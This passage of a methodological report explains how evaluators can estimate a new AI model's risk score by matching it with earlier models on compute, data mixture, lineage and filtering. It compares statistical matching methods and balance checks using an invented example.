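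For newer models, an outsider may have only one of the numbers needed to estimate training compute. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. Without the chip type and the length of the run, any estimate would probably be speculative.

Post-training compute is even harder to estimate. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI assumed that post-training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the model they were built on. For other models derived from GPT-4o, such as SearchGPT, it assumed between 1% and 100%. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone assessing cyber risk, given how much post-training raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score.

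When hardware details are scarce too, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute among models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would explain the undisclosed model's scores. An evaluator who matches models on this estimate is therefore matching them on measured behaviour. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how benchmarks depend on compute, and its database marks them so that users can filter them out. The method would also tend to give GPT-5 a higher estimate than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 very probably used less compute.

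### Inferring the data mixture from unprompted text

Without a prompt, a base model writes text that resembles its training data. Liu and colleagues used this to fill gaps in their database of open models. They gave each model only the marker that opens a document, collected 5,000 to 10,000 texts, and had GPT-4o-mini sort them into web text, code, books, reference works, academic writing and a few specialised types. One of the researchers labelled 258 real training documents by hand and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 86% of them.

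They then tested the method on models trained on three open text collections, whose true mixture they could check. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimated shares rise and fall exactly in line with the true ones. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of the variation in the true shares that the estimates account for.

| Kind of text | Correlation with the true share | Variation accounted for |
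|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.92 | 84% |
| Reference | 0.83 | 69% |
| Academic | 0.82 | 68% |
| Code | 0.68 | 46% |
| Books | 0.37 | 14% |

The correlation for web text (0.916 before rounding) is impressive, but it rests on three collections, which provide only three true mixtures however many models were trained on them. It may mostly show that the method can tell those three apart. The correlation can also be high when the estimated amounts are wrong. If three models had 40%, 60% and 80% web text and the method gave 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation would be perfect, yet a gap of 40 points between two models would appear as 20. Code is a particular worry, because its share was one of the most useful predictors of programming scores and the method recovers it only moderately well.

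More samples wouldn't help much. If a fifth of a model's output is code, 10,000 samples give that share to within about 0.8 percentage points, 95% of the time. The classifier's mistakes, and any difference between what a model read and what it writes, matter far more than sampling error. This method also can't measure rare subjects. A subject that takes up one document in 10,000 would appear about once on average, and a filter for hazardous biology might not detectably change the shares of these broad categories.

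Liu and colleagues left post-trained models out, so their correlations don't show how well the method would work on a finished assistant. It would probably work badly, because post-training teaches a model to write answers, and the classifier is instructed to count text laid out as a conversation as reference material. A chatbot trained mostly on web pages could therefore appear to have been trained on encyclopedias. Even some base models are affected. With no prompt, Qwen2-72B produced a school comprehension exercise with multiple-choice answers. Outsiders also usually can't send a commercial model an empty prompt, because the companies that sell access wrap every request in a conversation format.

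An evaluator could measure how much post-training distorts the results by sampling models from developers who release both a base model and its post-trained version. If the two give very different data mixtures, the method is no use for that developer's closed models, and the entry for training data should stay blank.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

The evaluator also needs to know each model's lineage, because related models may share hidden faults. A model can descend from another through its weights, distillation, or training on text the other model generated. Statistical tests are most conclusive for descent through weights.

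Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately will have unrelated weights even if they share a design and training text. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of the parent's weights close to where they were. To check whether one model was fine-tuned from another, a tester measures how similar their weights are and estimates how often unrelated models would be that similar by chance. One way to do this is to shuffle the order of the neurons (the small units that make up each layer) in one model. For independently trained models the order is arbitrary, so a shuffled copy should be about as similar to the other model as the original is. If the original is more similar than all of 999 shuffled copies, the chance of that happening between unrelated models is 1 in 1,000. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could also shuffle its neurons, so a careful tester first tries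 to line them up again.

A tester can see only a closed model's outputs. Testers usually give the closed model and the comparison model the same prompts and count how often they choose the same next word. Raw agreement proves little, since any two good models will complete "The capital of France is" in the same way. The tester needs prompts with many reasonable continuations, and a group of unrelated models of similar ability to show how much agreement is normal. High agreement could still come from shared weights, distillation or the same training text. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to each word are more sensitive, but most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached don't return them.

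A lineage test can miss a real relationship or report a false one, and the number of false reports grows with the number of possible parents the evaluator checks. Suppose a new model has one true parent among 40 candidates, and the test detects 90% of true parents but also flags 5% of unrelated models. It will flag about two unrelated models on average, so roughly two thirds of its reports will be wrong. Requiring stronger evidence for each pair reduces false reports but misses more real parents. The evaluator should ask for both error rates, measured on models whose history is known and which went through as much post-training as the ones in question. The evaluator should record a negative result as "no relationship found".

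### Entering a gap as a range

Dropping every model with an incomplete training record would leave candidates very unlike a new frontier model, because the models with the fullest records tend to be small and open. Filling each gap with a single best guess is no better, because evaluators will then use the guess in later calculations as if someone had measured it.

Alternatively, the evaluator can enter a range for each undisclosed value. They draw a value at random from each range, choose and weight the comparison models, and record the predicted risk score. Repeating this a thousand times gives a spread of predictions. If the spread is narrow, the missing facts didn't matter for this decision. If it is wide, the evaluator can fix one variable at a time to find which missing fact is responsible, then ask the developer about it.

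When two estimates depend on the same assumption, such as the share of top speed that a company's chips achieve, the evaluator should draw one value and use it for both. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the developer filtered hazardous biology, it is better to run the comparison each way and report both results than to invent a probability. An EU size band becomes a range with a floor of 10 trillion tokens and an upper limit that the evaluator has to justify from other evidence.

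Estimated ranges of training compute are much better at ruling out a close match than at confirming one. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at the low end of that range, GPT-4o took more than 400 times as much compute as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained for their filtering experiment, which took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4.5 almost certainly took more compute than GPT-4o, but the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 47, so an outsider could not tell whether the two models were within a fivefold limit.

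### How a family average brings the label back

Suppose a developer hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train its new model, A4. The earlier models in the family, A1, A2 and A3, took 1, 2 and 3 units, so an evaluator uses their average, 2, as an estimate for A4. A model from another company, B1, took 8 units. With this estimate, A4 seems to match A2 exactly and to be far from B1. But if A4 took 9 units, B1 is the closest match.

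The evaluator would describe this as matching on compute, but the compute figure for A4 came entirely from its name. If the developer had sold the same weights under the B family's name, the figure would have been 8. The more gaps the evaluator fills this way, the more alike models in a family will look. In a later test of content against labels, some of the content data would itself come from the labels.

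Extrapolating a model family's trend can be as misleading as using its average. Transformer estimated that the GPT family's trend implied 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. If GPT-4.5's training compute was within the range calculated above and GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, the trend overstated GPT-5's compute at least twofold.

Developers themselves sometimes fill gaps in training disclosure with information about the whole model family. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Google for publishing one document for a whole family even where the models and their training differ significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often show important differences within a family. If an evaluator copies Google's entry to every model it covers, the entries will match even where the models' training differed.

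Copying a value from one model to another is reasonable when the evaluator knows that they share it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they have the same pretraining compute despite their different names. The relationship between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear. OpenAI published a summary for Luna but apparently not for Sol, and AIAL could not tell whether this was because Luna is Sol's base model. Until someone confirms that it is, Luna's values are only weak evidence about Sol's. The evaluator can use them to suggest a range for Sol, wide enough to cover the largest known differences within model families, and note that the range is based on the shared name. Rerunning the comparison without such entries will show how much the result depends on them.

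### What a developer, a regulator and an outsider can conclude

| | Developer | EU regulator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Its own records for its own models, and estimates for rivals' | Can ask each company for its own count | A range, often tenfold or wider |
| Data mixture | Whatever it recorded | A high-level description, and the power to ask for more | Rough shares for open base models, and very little for closed assistants |
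| Lineage | Knows which of its models it built on, but may not know how much text from rivals' models it collected from the web | Can compare what different companies declare | Tests of weights for open models, and weaker tests of outputs for closed ones |

A developer can say with some confidence how its new model differs from its last one, but it is worth checking the records, because Anthropic's first answer about pressure on the chain of thought was mistaken. A developer usually can't say whether a rival's model would be a closer match. The EU's AI Office is better placed to answer that because it receives reports from many companies, but the companies write those reports themselves and may count the same thing differently.

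Outside researchers can often show that a proposed comparison is poor but can rarely confirm that one is good. Asking the developer a narrow question helps. A company that won't publish its compute figures may still confirm that a new model used less than five times the compute of a named earlier one, and that answer could narrow the range of plausible values more than any estimate from satellite images.

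## Selecting and weighting the comparison models

Once the record is as complete as possible, the evaluator has to decide which earlier models to use and how much weight to give each. Medical researchers and economists have faced the same problem for decades when comparing patients or towns. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) traces their work on matching back to the 1940s. They developed most of their methods for hundreds or thousands of cases, but an AI evaluator has one new model and perhaps half a dozen candidates with usable records. Some of the best-known methods fail with so few.

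### An invented example

The models and numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to predict how a new model, N, will score, from 0 to 100, in a full evaluation of biological misuse. The evaluator has six candidate comparison models, three from N's family and three from others. Compute is given as a base-10 logarithm, so 26 means 10^26 FLOP and an increase of 0.3 is about a doubling.

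| Model | Family | Compute (log10 FLOP) | Reinforcement-learning share of compute | Hazardous data filtered | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Own | 26.6 | 40% | No | 59 |
| A | Own | 25.8 | 5% | No | 22 |
| B | Own | 26.0 | 10% | No | 30 |
| C | Own | 25.2 | 10% | No | 12 |
| D | Other | 26.5 | 35% | No | 55 |
| E | Other | 26.7 | 50% | No | 61 |
| F | Other | 26.6 | 40% | Yes | 34 |

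A real evaluator would not have N's score yet. It is in the table so that readers can see how well each method would have done.

An evaluator who chooses comparison models by name would average the scores of A, B and C and predict 21.3 for N. N's actual score is nearly three times that. The gap is less alarming than it sounds because N is very different from these related models. B used about a quarter of N's compute and C about a twenty-fifth, and none of the three used more than 10% of its compute for reinforcement learning.

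### How many variables to use

When there are plenty of cases, Stuart recommends matching on any variable that might be a confounder, because leaving out a real confounder usually does more harm than including an unnecessary variable. She reports that studies that match only on a few convenient variables, such as demographics, generally do badly. When the sample is too small to match on many variables, she gives priority to those that probably affect the outcome. Alternatively, she recommends matching on a few of these and then checking how well the groups agree on all the other variables.

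For a handful of AI models, this means two or three variables. Filtering is an obvious choice for biological misuse because of the filtering experiments. The other two variables in the example are compute, which describes how much training a model had, and the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning, which describes what kind of training it was.

### Exact matching

Exact matching uses only candidates that have the same value as the new model on every chosen variable. No candidate in the example qualifies. F has the same compute and reinforcement-learning share as N, but its developer filtered the data.

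Exact matching often finds few pairs, even in large studies. Stuart cites a 1947 study that tried to match 671 people in one group with 523 in another on six categorical characteristics and found only 23 exact pairs. Exact matching on a continuous quantity such as compute will almost always fail.

Exact matching is still the best method for one or two yes-or-no facts that could change the score greatly. Requiring an exact match on filtering removes candidate F and leaves five others.

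### Coarsened exact matching

Coarsened exact matching relaxes the rule by sorting each variable into bins. In Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, the procedure has three steps. The researcher chooses the bins, keeps the cases that fall in the same bin on every variable, and then goes back to the original values for the analysis. The paper gives each matched comparison case in a group s this weight:

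> weight = (all matched comparison cases ÷ all matched treated cases) × (treated cases in s ÷ comparison cases in s)

"Treated" cases are the ones under study, such as patients who took a drug. With one new model, there is one treated case and one group, so every candidate in that group always gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0.

Suppose the evaluator groups models by compute, using bins half a unit wide, with one running from 26.5 up to 27, and by reinforcement-learning share, with cutoffs at 20% and 60%. D and E then fall in the same group as N, and their average gives a prediction of 58 for N.

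This method is attractive because the researcher sets the largest tolerable gap on each variable beforehand. With most other methods, the researcher fixes the number of matches and finds out afterwards how good they are. Iacus and colleagues want the bins to follow real divisions in the subject, as when a study of education separates people who finished college from people who didn't. The method also tolerates some error in the data. If an outside estimate of a model's compute is wrong but still falls in the right bin, the matches stay the same.

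With six candidates, however, moving a single bin boundary can change the prediction. Dividing the reinforcement-learning share at 45% would have excluded E and given a prediction of 55. Dividing it at 40%, with N in the upper bin, would have excluded D and given a prediction of 61. D's compute is also at the edge of its bin, so a slightly lower estimate would have excluded it.

When a treated case has no match, Iacus and colleagues see three options for the researcher: give up on an answer, extrapolate from a statistical model, or narrow the question to the treated cases that do have matches. An evaluator with only one new model can't narrow the question this way, because no model would be left to evaluate.

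### Calipers

A caliper limits how far a candidate may be from the new model. The evaluator measures the distance from the new model, so the new model can't be right beside a boundary, as it can with bins. If the evaluator allows a gap of up to 0.3 on compute (a factor of two) and 10 percentage points on the reinforcement-learning share, and requires a match on filtering, D and E qualify.

Iacus and colleagues object that calipers ignore real divisions. A caliper of five years of education could match a college dropout with a first-year graduate student. Similarly, a caliper of 5 percentage points on reinforcement learning would match a model that has none with one that has 4%, even though having some rather than none may matter more than the difference between 35% and 40%.

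The conventional width in statistics, which Stuart gives as a quarter of a standard deviation, is meant for propensity scores, which come later in this section. It would work badly for content variables. Among the six candidates, the standard deviation is 0.58 for compute and 19 points for the reinforcement-learning share, so the limits would be about 0.14 and 4.7 points. D exceeds the second limit by a fraction of a point, and E exceeds it by a wide margin. Only F, which the filtering rule has already excluded, is within both limits. It is better to base the width on what is known about the variable, such as how much a doubling of compute usually changes the score.

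### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour matching ranks the candidates by distance and takes the closest one or few. The evaluator can combine several variables into one standardised Euclidean distance by dividing the difference in each variable by that variable's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

The Mahalanobis distance also allows for variables that tend to rise together:

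> distance = √[(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)]

Here x and y are the lists of values for the two models, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances among the candidates. In the example, models with more compute also tend to have a larger reinforcement-learning share (correlation 0.87). A candidate with more of both than N is therefore less unusual than one with more of one and less of the other, so the formula puts it closer to N.

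| Candidate | Standardised Euclidean distance from N | Mahalanobis distance from N |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| B | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| A | 2.31 | 1.89 |
| C | 2.89 | 2.63 |

Both distances use only the two numerical variables, and both make F a perfect match for N. F scored 34, so N would look 25 points riskier than an apparently identical model. The comparison is misleading because F's developer removed the hazardous data and N's developer did not.

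The evaluator could add filtering to the distance as a binary variable. F's standardised Euclidean distance would then be 2.45, making it farther away than A. But that figure depends on how rare filtering is among the candidates. If three of the six had been filtered instead of one, the same difference would have counted for only 1.83, though its effect on the risk would be no smaller. Requiring an exact match on filtering avoids this problem.

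According to Stuart, the Mahalanobis distance can work quite well with fewer than eight variables, but less well with many variables or with values far from a bell curve. With only a handful of models, the limit on variables is even lower, because the formula uses the inverse of Σ. That inverse doesn't exist unless there are more candidates than variables, and the estimate becomes unreliable well before the number of variables reaches the number of candidates. Even the correlation of 0.87 in the example comes from only six models.

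King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, prefer an ordinary Euclidean distance for applied work, with each variable scaled by its importance. This suits AI evaluators, who know something about what drives a risk score but have too few models to estimate a correlation. However, someone has to choose the scales and defend them. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation is also a choice, since it treats all variables as equally important.

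The evaluator must also decide how many neighbours to use. Adding neighbours makes the prediction less dependent on the quirks of any one model, but each is a worse match than the one before. Among the unfiltered candidates, the closest model alone gives a prediction of 55, while averaging the closest two gives 58, the closest three 48.7, and all five 36. The third neighbour, B, is more than three times as far from N as E is, so two is a natural cutoff here, though real candidates won't always separate so clearly.

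### Weights from synthetic control

D and E are both close to N, but D is closer, and an equal average doesn't reflect that. The synthetic control method uses a formula to choose the weights. Economists developed it to study events that happen to one large unit, such as a country. An evaluator's situation is more like that than like a medical study with hundreds of patients.

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method with the effect of German reunification in 1990 on the West German economy. No other country was a good stand-in for West Germany. Austria was the closest on the measures used, but its income per person in the 1980s was $14,817, against $15,809 for West Germany. The average for 16 industrialised countries was $13,669. A mixture of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands had an income per person of $15,802 and closely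 matched West Germany on most of the other measures, such as schooling and investment. The mixture's income after 1990 served as an estimate of what West Germany's would have been without reunification.

To find the weights, the researcher minimises this sum over all the variables:

> sum of: importance × (value for the new case − weighted average of the candidates' values)²

No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The prediction is the average of the candidates' outcomes, using these weights.

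For N, once filtering has ruled out F, the formula gives weight only to D and E. If the evaluator standardises both variables and treats them as equally important, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36. Rounding them to 2/3 and 1/3 makes the sums easy and matches N's reinforcement-learning share exactly, with a very small gap left on compute. The prediction is:

> 2/3 × 55 + 1/3 × 61 = 57

Dividing importance differently between compute and reinforcement learning makes little difference here. If nearly all of it goes to compute, the weights approach one half each and the prediction approaches 58, while the prediction stays at 57 if nearly all of it goes to reinforcement learning.

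Usually only a few candidates receive any weight. N lies slightly outside the range that mixtures of the candidates can reach, and Abadie explains that in such cases the number of candidates with weight is normally no greater than the number of variables. Because the list is short, experts can judge whether D or E is unsuitable for a reason the variables don't cover.

The ban on negative weights prevents extrapolation. An ordinary linear regression of risk score on compute and reinforcement-learning share, fitted to the five unfiltered models, also predicts N's score well, at 56.5. But written as a weighted average, the prediction gives C a weight of −0.07, so a higher score for C would have lowered the prediction for N, which makes no sense as a comparison. In Abadie's German example, regression gives four countries negative weights. Regression also matches the new case's values perfectly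 however different the candidates are from it, so the fit doesn't show when none of them is a suitable comparison.

Weighting can also introduce interpolation bias. A mixture of a very small model and a very large one could match N's compute exactly, but if risk doesn't rise in a straight line between them, their average score could be far from N's. Abadie therefore recommends excluding unsuitable cases from the pool before calculating any weights. An AI evaluator can do this with a generous caliper.

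The method also loses much of its usual support when evaluators apply it to AI models. Economists trust a synthetic control mainly because it has tracked the real country's outcome for a long time before the event. The German mixture followed West German income closely for the 30 years from 1960. A new AI model has no such history, so evaluators can't use earlier scores to find differences that the record missed. Over-fitting is also a risk when the history is short, because a mixture can match the new case by luck. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) offers principles for preventing over-fitting and validating the results. Evaluators should treat the weights as a tidy way to average close matches and not claim the reliability that economists get from decades of data.

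### Why propensity scores are of little use here

The most widely used matching method instead uses the propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) define in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* as the probability that a case receives the treatment, given its observed characteristics. If older patients and smokers are more likely to receive a drug, an elderly smoker has a higher score than a young non-smoker. They proved that adjusting for this score is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed characteristics, so a researcher with fifty variables can match patients on the score alone.

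Researchers usually have to estimate the score from the data, and for that they need many treated cases. If "treatment" means being the new model, there is one. The usual estimate comes from a logistic curve:

> score = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(a + b × compute + c × reinforcement-learning share + d × filtering))]

In the example, some combination of the three variables separates N perfectly from all six candidates. The fit then keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the calculation never converges. N's score moves towards 1 and every candidate's score moves towards 0, so C, with a twenty-fifth of N's compute, looks as good a match as D.

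The probability also has no clear meaning here. A patient might or might not have received a drug, but nobody picked N from a list of seven models to be the new one. Abadie makes the same point about German reunification by asking which country France would have reunified with. Even where such probabilities make sense, he says that estimating them is "often hopeless" with one or a few treated cases.

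Propensity scores could still help with a different question, such as how a new training recipe affects models. If 200 models had been trained with the recipe and 300 had not, an evaluator could estimate each model's probability of receiving it and match models on that probability. This use of the method also has prominent critics.

### King and Nielsen's objection

King and Nielsen argue that researchers shouldn't match on propensity scores, although they accept other uses of the scores. They compare matching to two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised trial, a coin toss decides each patient's treatment, so the two groups are alike only on average. In a fully blocked trial, the researcher first pairs patients who have the same characteristics and then tosses a coin within each pair, so the groups are alike from the start. Matching directly on the characteristics can imitate a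 fully blocked trial, but matching on a propensity score can at best imitate a completely randomised one, because two people with the same score may have very different characteristics.

King and Nielsen also found that stricter matching on propensity scores can make the groups less balanced, which they call the propensity score paradox. Researchers often discard the pairs whose scores differ most. Once the remaining scores are all about equal, this amounts to discarding pairs at random. King and Nielsen illustrate the harm with two groups that each contain one man and one woman. The groups are perfectly balanced, but if the researcher drops one person from each at random, half the time a man is left to be compared with a woman.

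King and Nielsen simulated 100 data sets with two characteristics and estimated the treatment's effect in each with 512 different regression models. As they tightened the match on propensity scores, the 512 estimates first converged and then diverged. With Mahalanobis matching, the estimates kept converging. They saw a similar pattern in two published studies and in almost all of more than 20 unpublished data sets.

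Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that the paradox is not a legitimate concern. Two people with equal scores may differ, but the differences are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measure of imbalance can't show this because it ignores the direction of each difference. Wan simulated a study of 1,500 people 5,000 times. As the matching became stricter, the average difference between the groups stayed near zero, while a measure that ignored direction rose because fewer pairs remained. Wan also attributes the bias that King and Nielsen reported to their rule of taking the largest of the 512 estimates. They had chosen that rule to imitate a researcher who wants a big effect.

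*On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) makes a narrower criticism, which applies to studies that use each comparison case only once. It finds that matching on the raw characteristics, as King and Nielsen recommend, would make the problem it identifies worse. This matters when many treated cases share the same few possible matches, but not when a single new model is being matched.

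Wan's defence is strong for a large study, but it doesn't help an AI evaluator with one new model. It relies on differences cancelling out over many pairs, and one new model supplies only one pair. If the comparison model was trained on filtered data and the new model was not, there is no second pair with the opposite mismatch to offset the difference. Whoever is right about large studies, an evaluator with one new model should match on the content variables themselves.

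### What the predictions mean

| Comparison set | Predicted score for N | N's score minus the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally (family name) | 21.3 | 37.7 |
| F (nearest on compute and reinforcement learning) | 34 | 25 |
| D (nearest after an exact match on filtering) | 55 | 4 |
| D and E equally (bins or calipers) | 58 | 1 |
| D at 2/3 and E at 1/3 (synthetic-control weights) | 57 | 2 |

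Judging by the last three predictions, N is about as risky as one would expect from its inputs. A gap of 1 to 4 points needs no special explanation when D and E differ by 6. The evaluator has no reason to think that N's developer did something unusual that the record missed, though two models are only weak evidence that the developer didn't.

This doesn't make N safe. If the developer's limit for release without extra safeguards is 50, then N, D and E all exceed it. Models with these inputs, including N, are risky. An evaluator who reports only that N is "in line with comparable models" would be telling the truth but would be likely to mislead readers.

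The family comparison predicted N's score very badly, but existing users still need it. A company switching from B to N will see the score almost double, from 30 to 59, and should review any staff rules it wrote with B in mind. Comparing N with the family average of 21.3 shows how far the product line has moved, but does not show that N is unusually dangerous for a model of its kind.

F matches N in compute and reinforcement-learning share but was trained on filtered data, so the 25-point gap is a rough first estimate of what filtering might have achieved for N. F comes from another developer, though, and may differ from N in many other ways.

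### Fixing the set before seeing the scores

The evaluator should choose the comparison set before seeing any risk scores. Six candidates can form 63 different sets even if every member counts equally, and in the example the sets' predictions range from 12 to 61. Someone who has seen the scores can make N look ordinary by choosing E or alarming by choosing C.

Few people would be so blatant, but small, defensible choices can have a similar effect. Moving one boundary in the coarsened matching changed the prediction from 55 to 61. A developer who preferred the higher figure, because it made N look slightly safer than expected, could easily find a reason for that boundary. King and Nielsen show that choosing among estimates after seeing them biases the result, even if each estimate is unbiased. They also cite psychological findings that people do this without noticing and that experts are especially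 overconfident about avoiding it. Wan, who rejects most of their argument, agrees that picking the best result from many models is biased.

The written protocol that Rosenbaum recommends should therefore cover the choice of comparison models as well as the question. Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023), in *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, count this kind of choice as part of a study's design. Stuart adds that researchers who haven't used the outcomes may repeat the matching as often as needed and keep the version with the best balance, because balance depends only on the characteristics. Abadie notes that researchers can publish synthetic-control weights before the outcome exists.

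An AI evaluator can add the following to the written question, and date the document before the new model's full evaluation begins:

- the list of candidates, and the reason for leaving out any obvious one
- the content variables, and which of them need an exact match
- the bins, calipers or scales, with a reason for each
- the number of neighbours or the formula for the weights
- what happens if no candidate qualifies
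- the final comparison set and its weights.

If the evaluator has already seen the candidates' published scores, a colleague who doesn't follow the field closely could choose the set from a copy of the record with the scores removed. Better still, the evaluator can write the rule for the next model while evaluating this one, before anyone knows the next model's inputs. The rule should be precise enough for a computer to apply, so that the evaluator can rerun it when some entries are ranges.

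If an evaluator discovers a real mistake after seeing the scores, such as a candidate whose data turns out to have been filtered, they should correct it and report both the original and corrected predictions, with the date and reason for the change. For example, if F had wrongly been recorded as unfiltered, the original prediction for N would have been 34 and the corrected one 57.

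## Checking balance and overlap

An evaluator who chooses a comparison set before seeing any scores can still end up with a poor match for the new model. Checking balance and overlap can reveal this. Balance is how closely the weighted set agrees with the new model on each content variable. Overlap means that some earlier models have similar combinations of values on those variables to the new model. Neither check uses risk scores, so the evaluator can do both before fixing the set.

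### The standardised difference

In the invented example, compute is on a logarithmic scale and the reinforcement-learning share is in percentage points, so the raw gaps are hard to compare. Dividing each gap by that variable's spread puts them in the same units:

> standardised difference = (new model's value − weighted average of the comparison set) ÷ standard deviation among the candidates

The usual balance check in medicine compares two groups. Stuart divides the difference between their averages by the standard deviation in the treated group. A single new model has no standard deviation, so the evaluator has to use the standard deviation among the candidate comparison models instead. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) recommends comparing a weighted sample with a target in much this way, and notes that the target can be a single individual.

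The standard deviations among the six candidates are 0.58 for compute and 19 points for the reinforcement-learning share. The new model, N, has a compute value of 26.6, and its three relatives average 25.67. The gap of 0.93, divided by 0.58, gives a standardised difference of 1.61. The table shows the results for several possible sets:

| Comparison set | Compute | Reinforcement-learning share | Filtering | Prediction for N |
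|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally (family name) | 1.61 | 1.67 | 0 | 21.3 |
| F alone | 0 | 0 | −2.45 | 34 |
| B, D and E equally | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0 | 48.7 |
| D alone | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0 | 55 |
| D and E equally | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 58 |
| D at 2/3 and E at 1/3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 57 |

A positive difference means that N has a higher value than the set. The family set is far below N on both numerical variables. F's difference of −2.45 on filtering shows why it is important to check every recorded variable, including any not used to choose the set.

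### How small is small enough

Researchers commonly use limits of 0.1 and 0.25. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, says that some researchers treat a difference of 0.1 as meaningful, but that there is no consensus. If two groups of equal size both follow bell curves with the same spread, a difference of 0.1 means that about 7.7% of the area covered by the two curves does not overlap.

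The larger limit, a quarter of a standard deviation, has a longer history. Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, trace it to William Cochran in 1968. Stuart cites a 2001 paper by Donald Rubin for it. Rubin's limit was for deciding when to trust regression to remove the remaining differences, and it drew on simulations in which the outcome didn't quite follow a straight line. Other researchers use 0.2, which *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) treats as the common criterion. Cohn and Zubizarreta (2021), in *Profile Matching for the Generalization and Personalization of Causal Inferences*, consider the best choice of limit an open question.

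None of these limits came from work on AI models. In the example, a limit of 0.1 allows N to have about 14% more compute than the set, and a limit of 0.25 allows about 40% more. Whether 40% more compute matters depends on how strongly compute affects the risk score. Imai and colleagues use a simple model in which the error from an imbalance equals its size multiplied by the variable's effect on the outcome, so a small imbalance on a variable with a large effect can cause more error than a large imbalance on a variable with a small effect. They conclude that no level of imbalance is always safe, and that researchers should keep reducing it as long as they don't lose too much precision.

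Once the set is fixed, the evaluator can roughly estimate these effects from the candidates' scores. In a straight-line fit to the five unfiltered models, the risk score rises by about 13 points for each standard deviation of compute and about 8 for each standard deviation of reinforcement-learning share. By this estimate, the family set's imbalances explain about 35 of the 38 points by which it missed N's score, while an imbalance of 0.1 on compute corresponds to only 1.3 points. Five models are too few to estimate these effects precisely, but the estimate is more informative about N than a limit borrowed from medicine.

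The standardised difference also depends on which candidates are in the pool. Suppose the evaluator adds an old model with a compute value of 23. The standard deviation rises from 0.58 to 1.30, and the family set's difference on compute falls from 1.61 to 0.72, even though N and its relatives have not changed. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the pool and its standard deviations in the written protocol, and can also report the raw gaps.

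### Why significance tests are the wrong check

Many published studies treat a statistically insignificant difference between two groups as evidence of balance, which Imai and colleagues call a fallacy. They took data on 428 students at a school with a programme to reduce dropout and 434 at a comparison school. The two groups' earlier mathematics scores differed. They then discarded more and more comparison students at random, which left the average gap in scores unchanged but reduced the test's power to detect it. The t-statistic, a common measure of significance, fell from 3.7 to 1.6. Researchers usually call anything below 2 insignificant, so they would have judged the groups balanced.

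A significance test has very little power with only a handful of AI models. N used more than eight times as much compute as its relatives typically did, yet a t-test comparing N with A, B and C on compute gives a p-value of 0.19, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the evaluator drops A, the match gets worse, with the gap growing from 0.93 to 1.0, but the p-value rises to 0.39, which makes the match look better.

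The evaluator needs to know how different these particular models are, whatever the reason. A significance test doesn't measure this, because it assesses whether chance could explain a difference. Imai and colleagues want a measure of balance that describes the cases actually in the comparison and doesn't change just because there are fewer of them. The standardised difference meets both requirements if the evaluator holds the standard deviation fixed.

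### When the averages match but the models don't

Suppose a new model has a compute value of 26. The evaluator gives equal weight to two candidates, one at 25 that scored 5 and one at 27 that scored 90. Their average compute is 26, so the standardised difference is zero, and the predicted score is 47.5. But if dangerous skill appears mostly in the largest models, a typical model at 26 might score only 25. The prediction would then be 22.5 points too high, even though compute is perfectly balanced.

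*Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses* (2023) gives a formula that separates this error from the kind that a balance check can find:

> error = (expected score at the new model's inputs − expected score at the set's average inputs) + (expected score at the set's average inputs − weighted average of the members' expected scores)

The first bracket is extrapolation bias, which disappears when the averages match exactly. The second is interpolation bias, which matching the averages does not reduce. A single nearest neighbour has no interpolation bias, but it has some extrapolation bias unless it matches the new model perfectly. Cohn and Zubizarreta note that matching averages is enough when the outcome is linear in each variable. Otherwise the set may also have to match on squares and combinations of the variables.

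Combinations matter when one variable changes the effect of another. For example, reinforcement learning might produce dangerous skills only in a model with enough pretraining. A small model with heavy reinforcement learning and a large one with very little could match a new model on average, but neither would have the combination that makes the new model dangerous.

Austin simulated a similar problem in datasets of 1,000 subjects. The outcome depended on two characteristics and on their product, and the treatment had no effect. When the matching left out the product, each characteristic differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the groups, but the product differed by 0.45, and the treatment appeared to have an effect of 0.35. Including the product in the matching reduced the apparent effect to 0.02.

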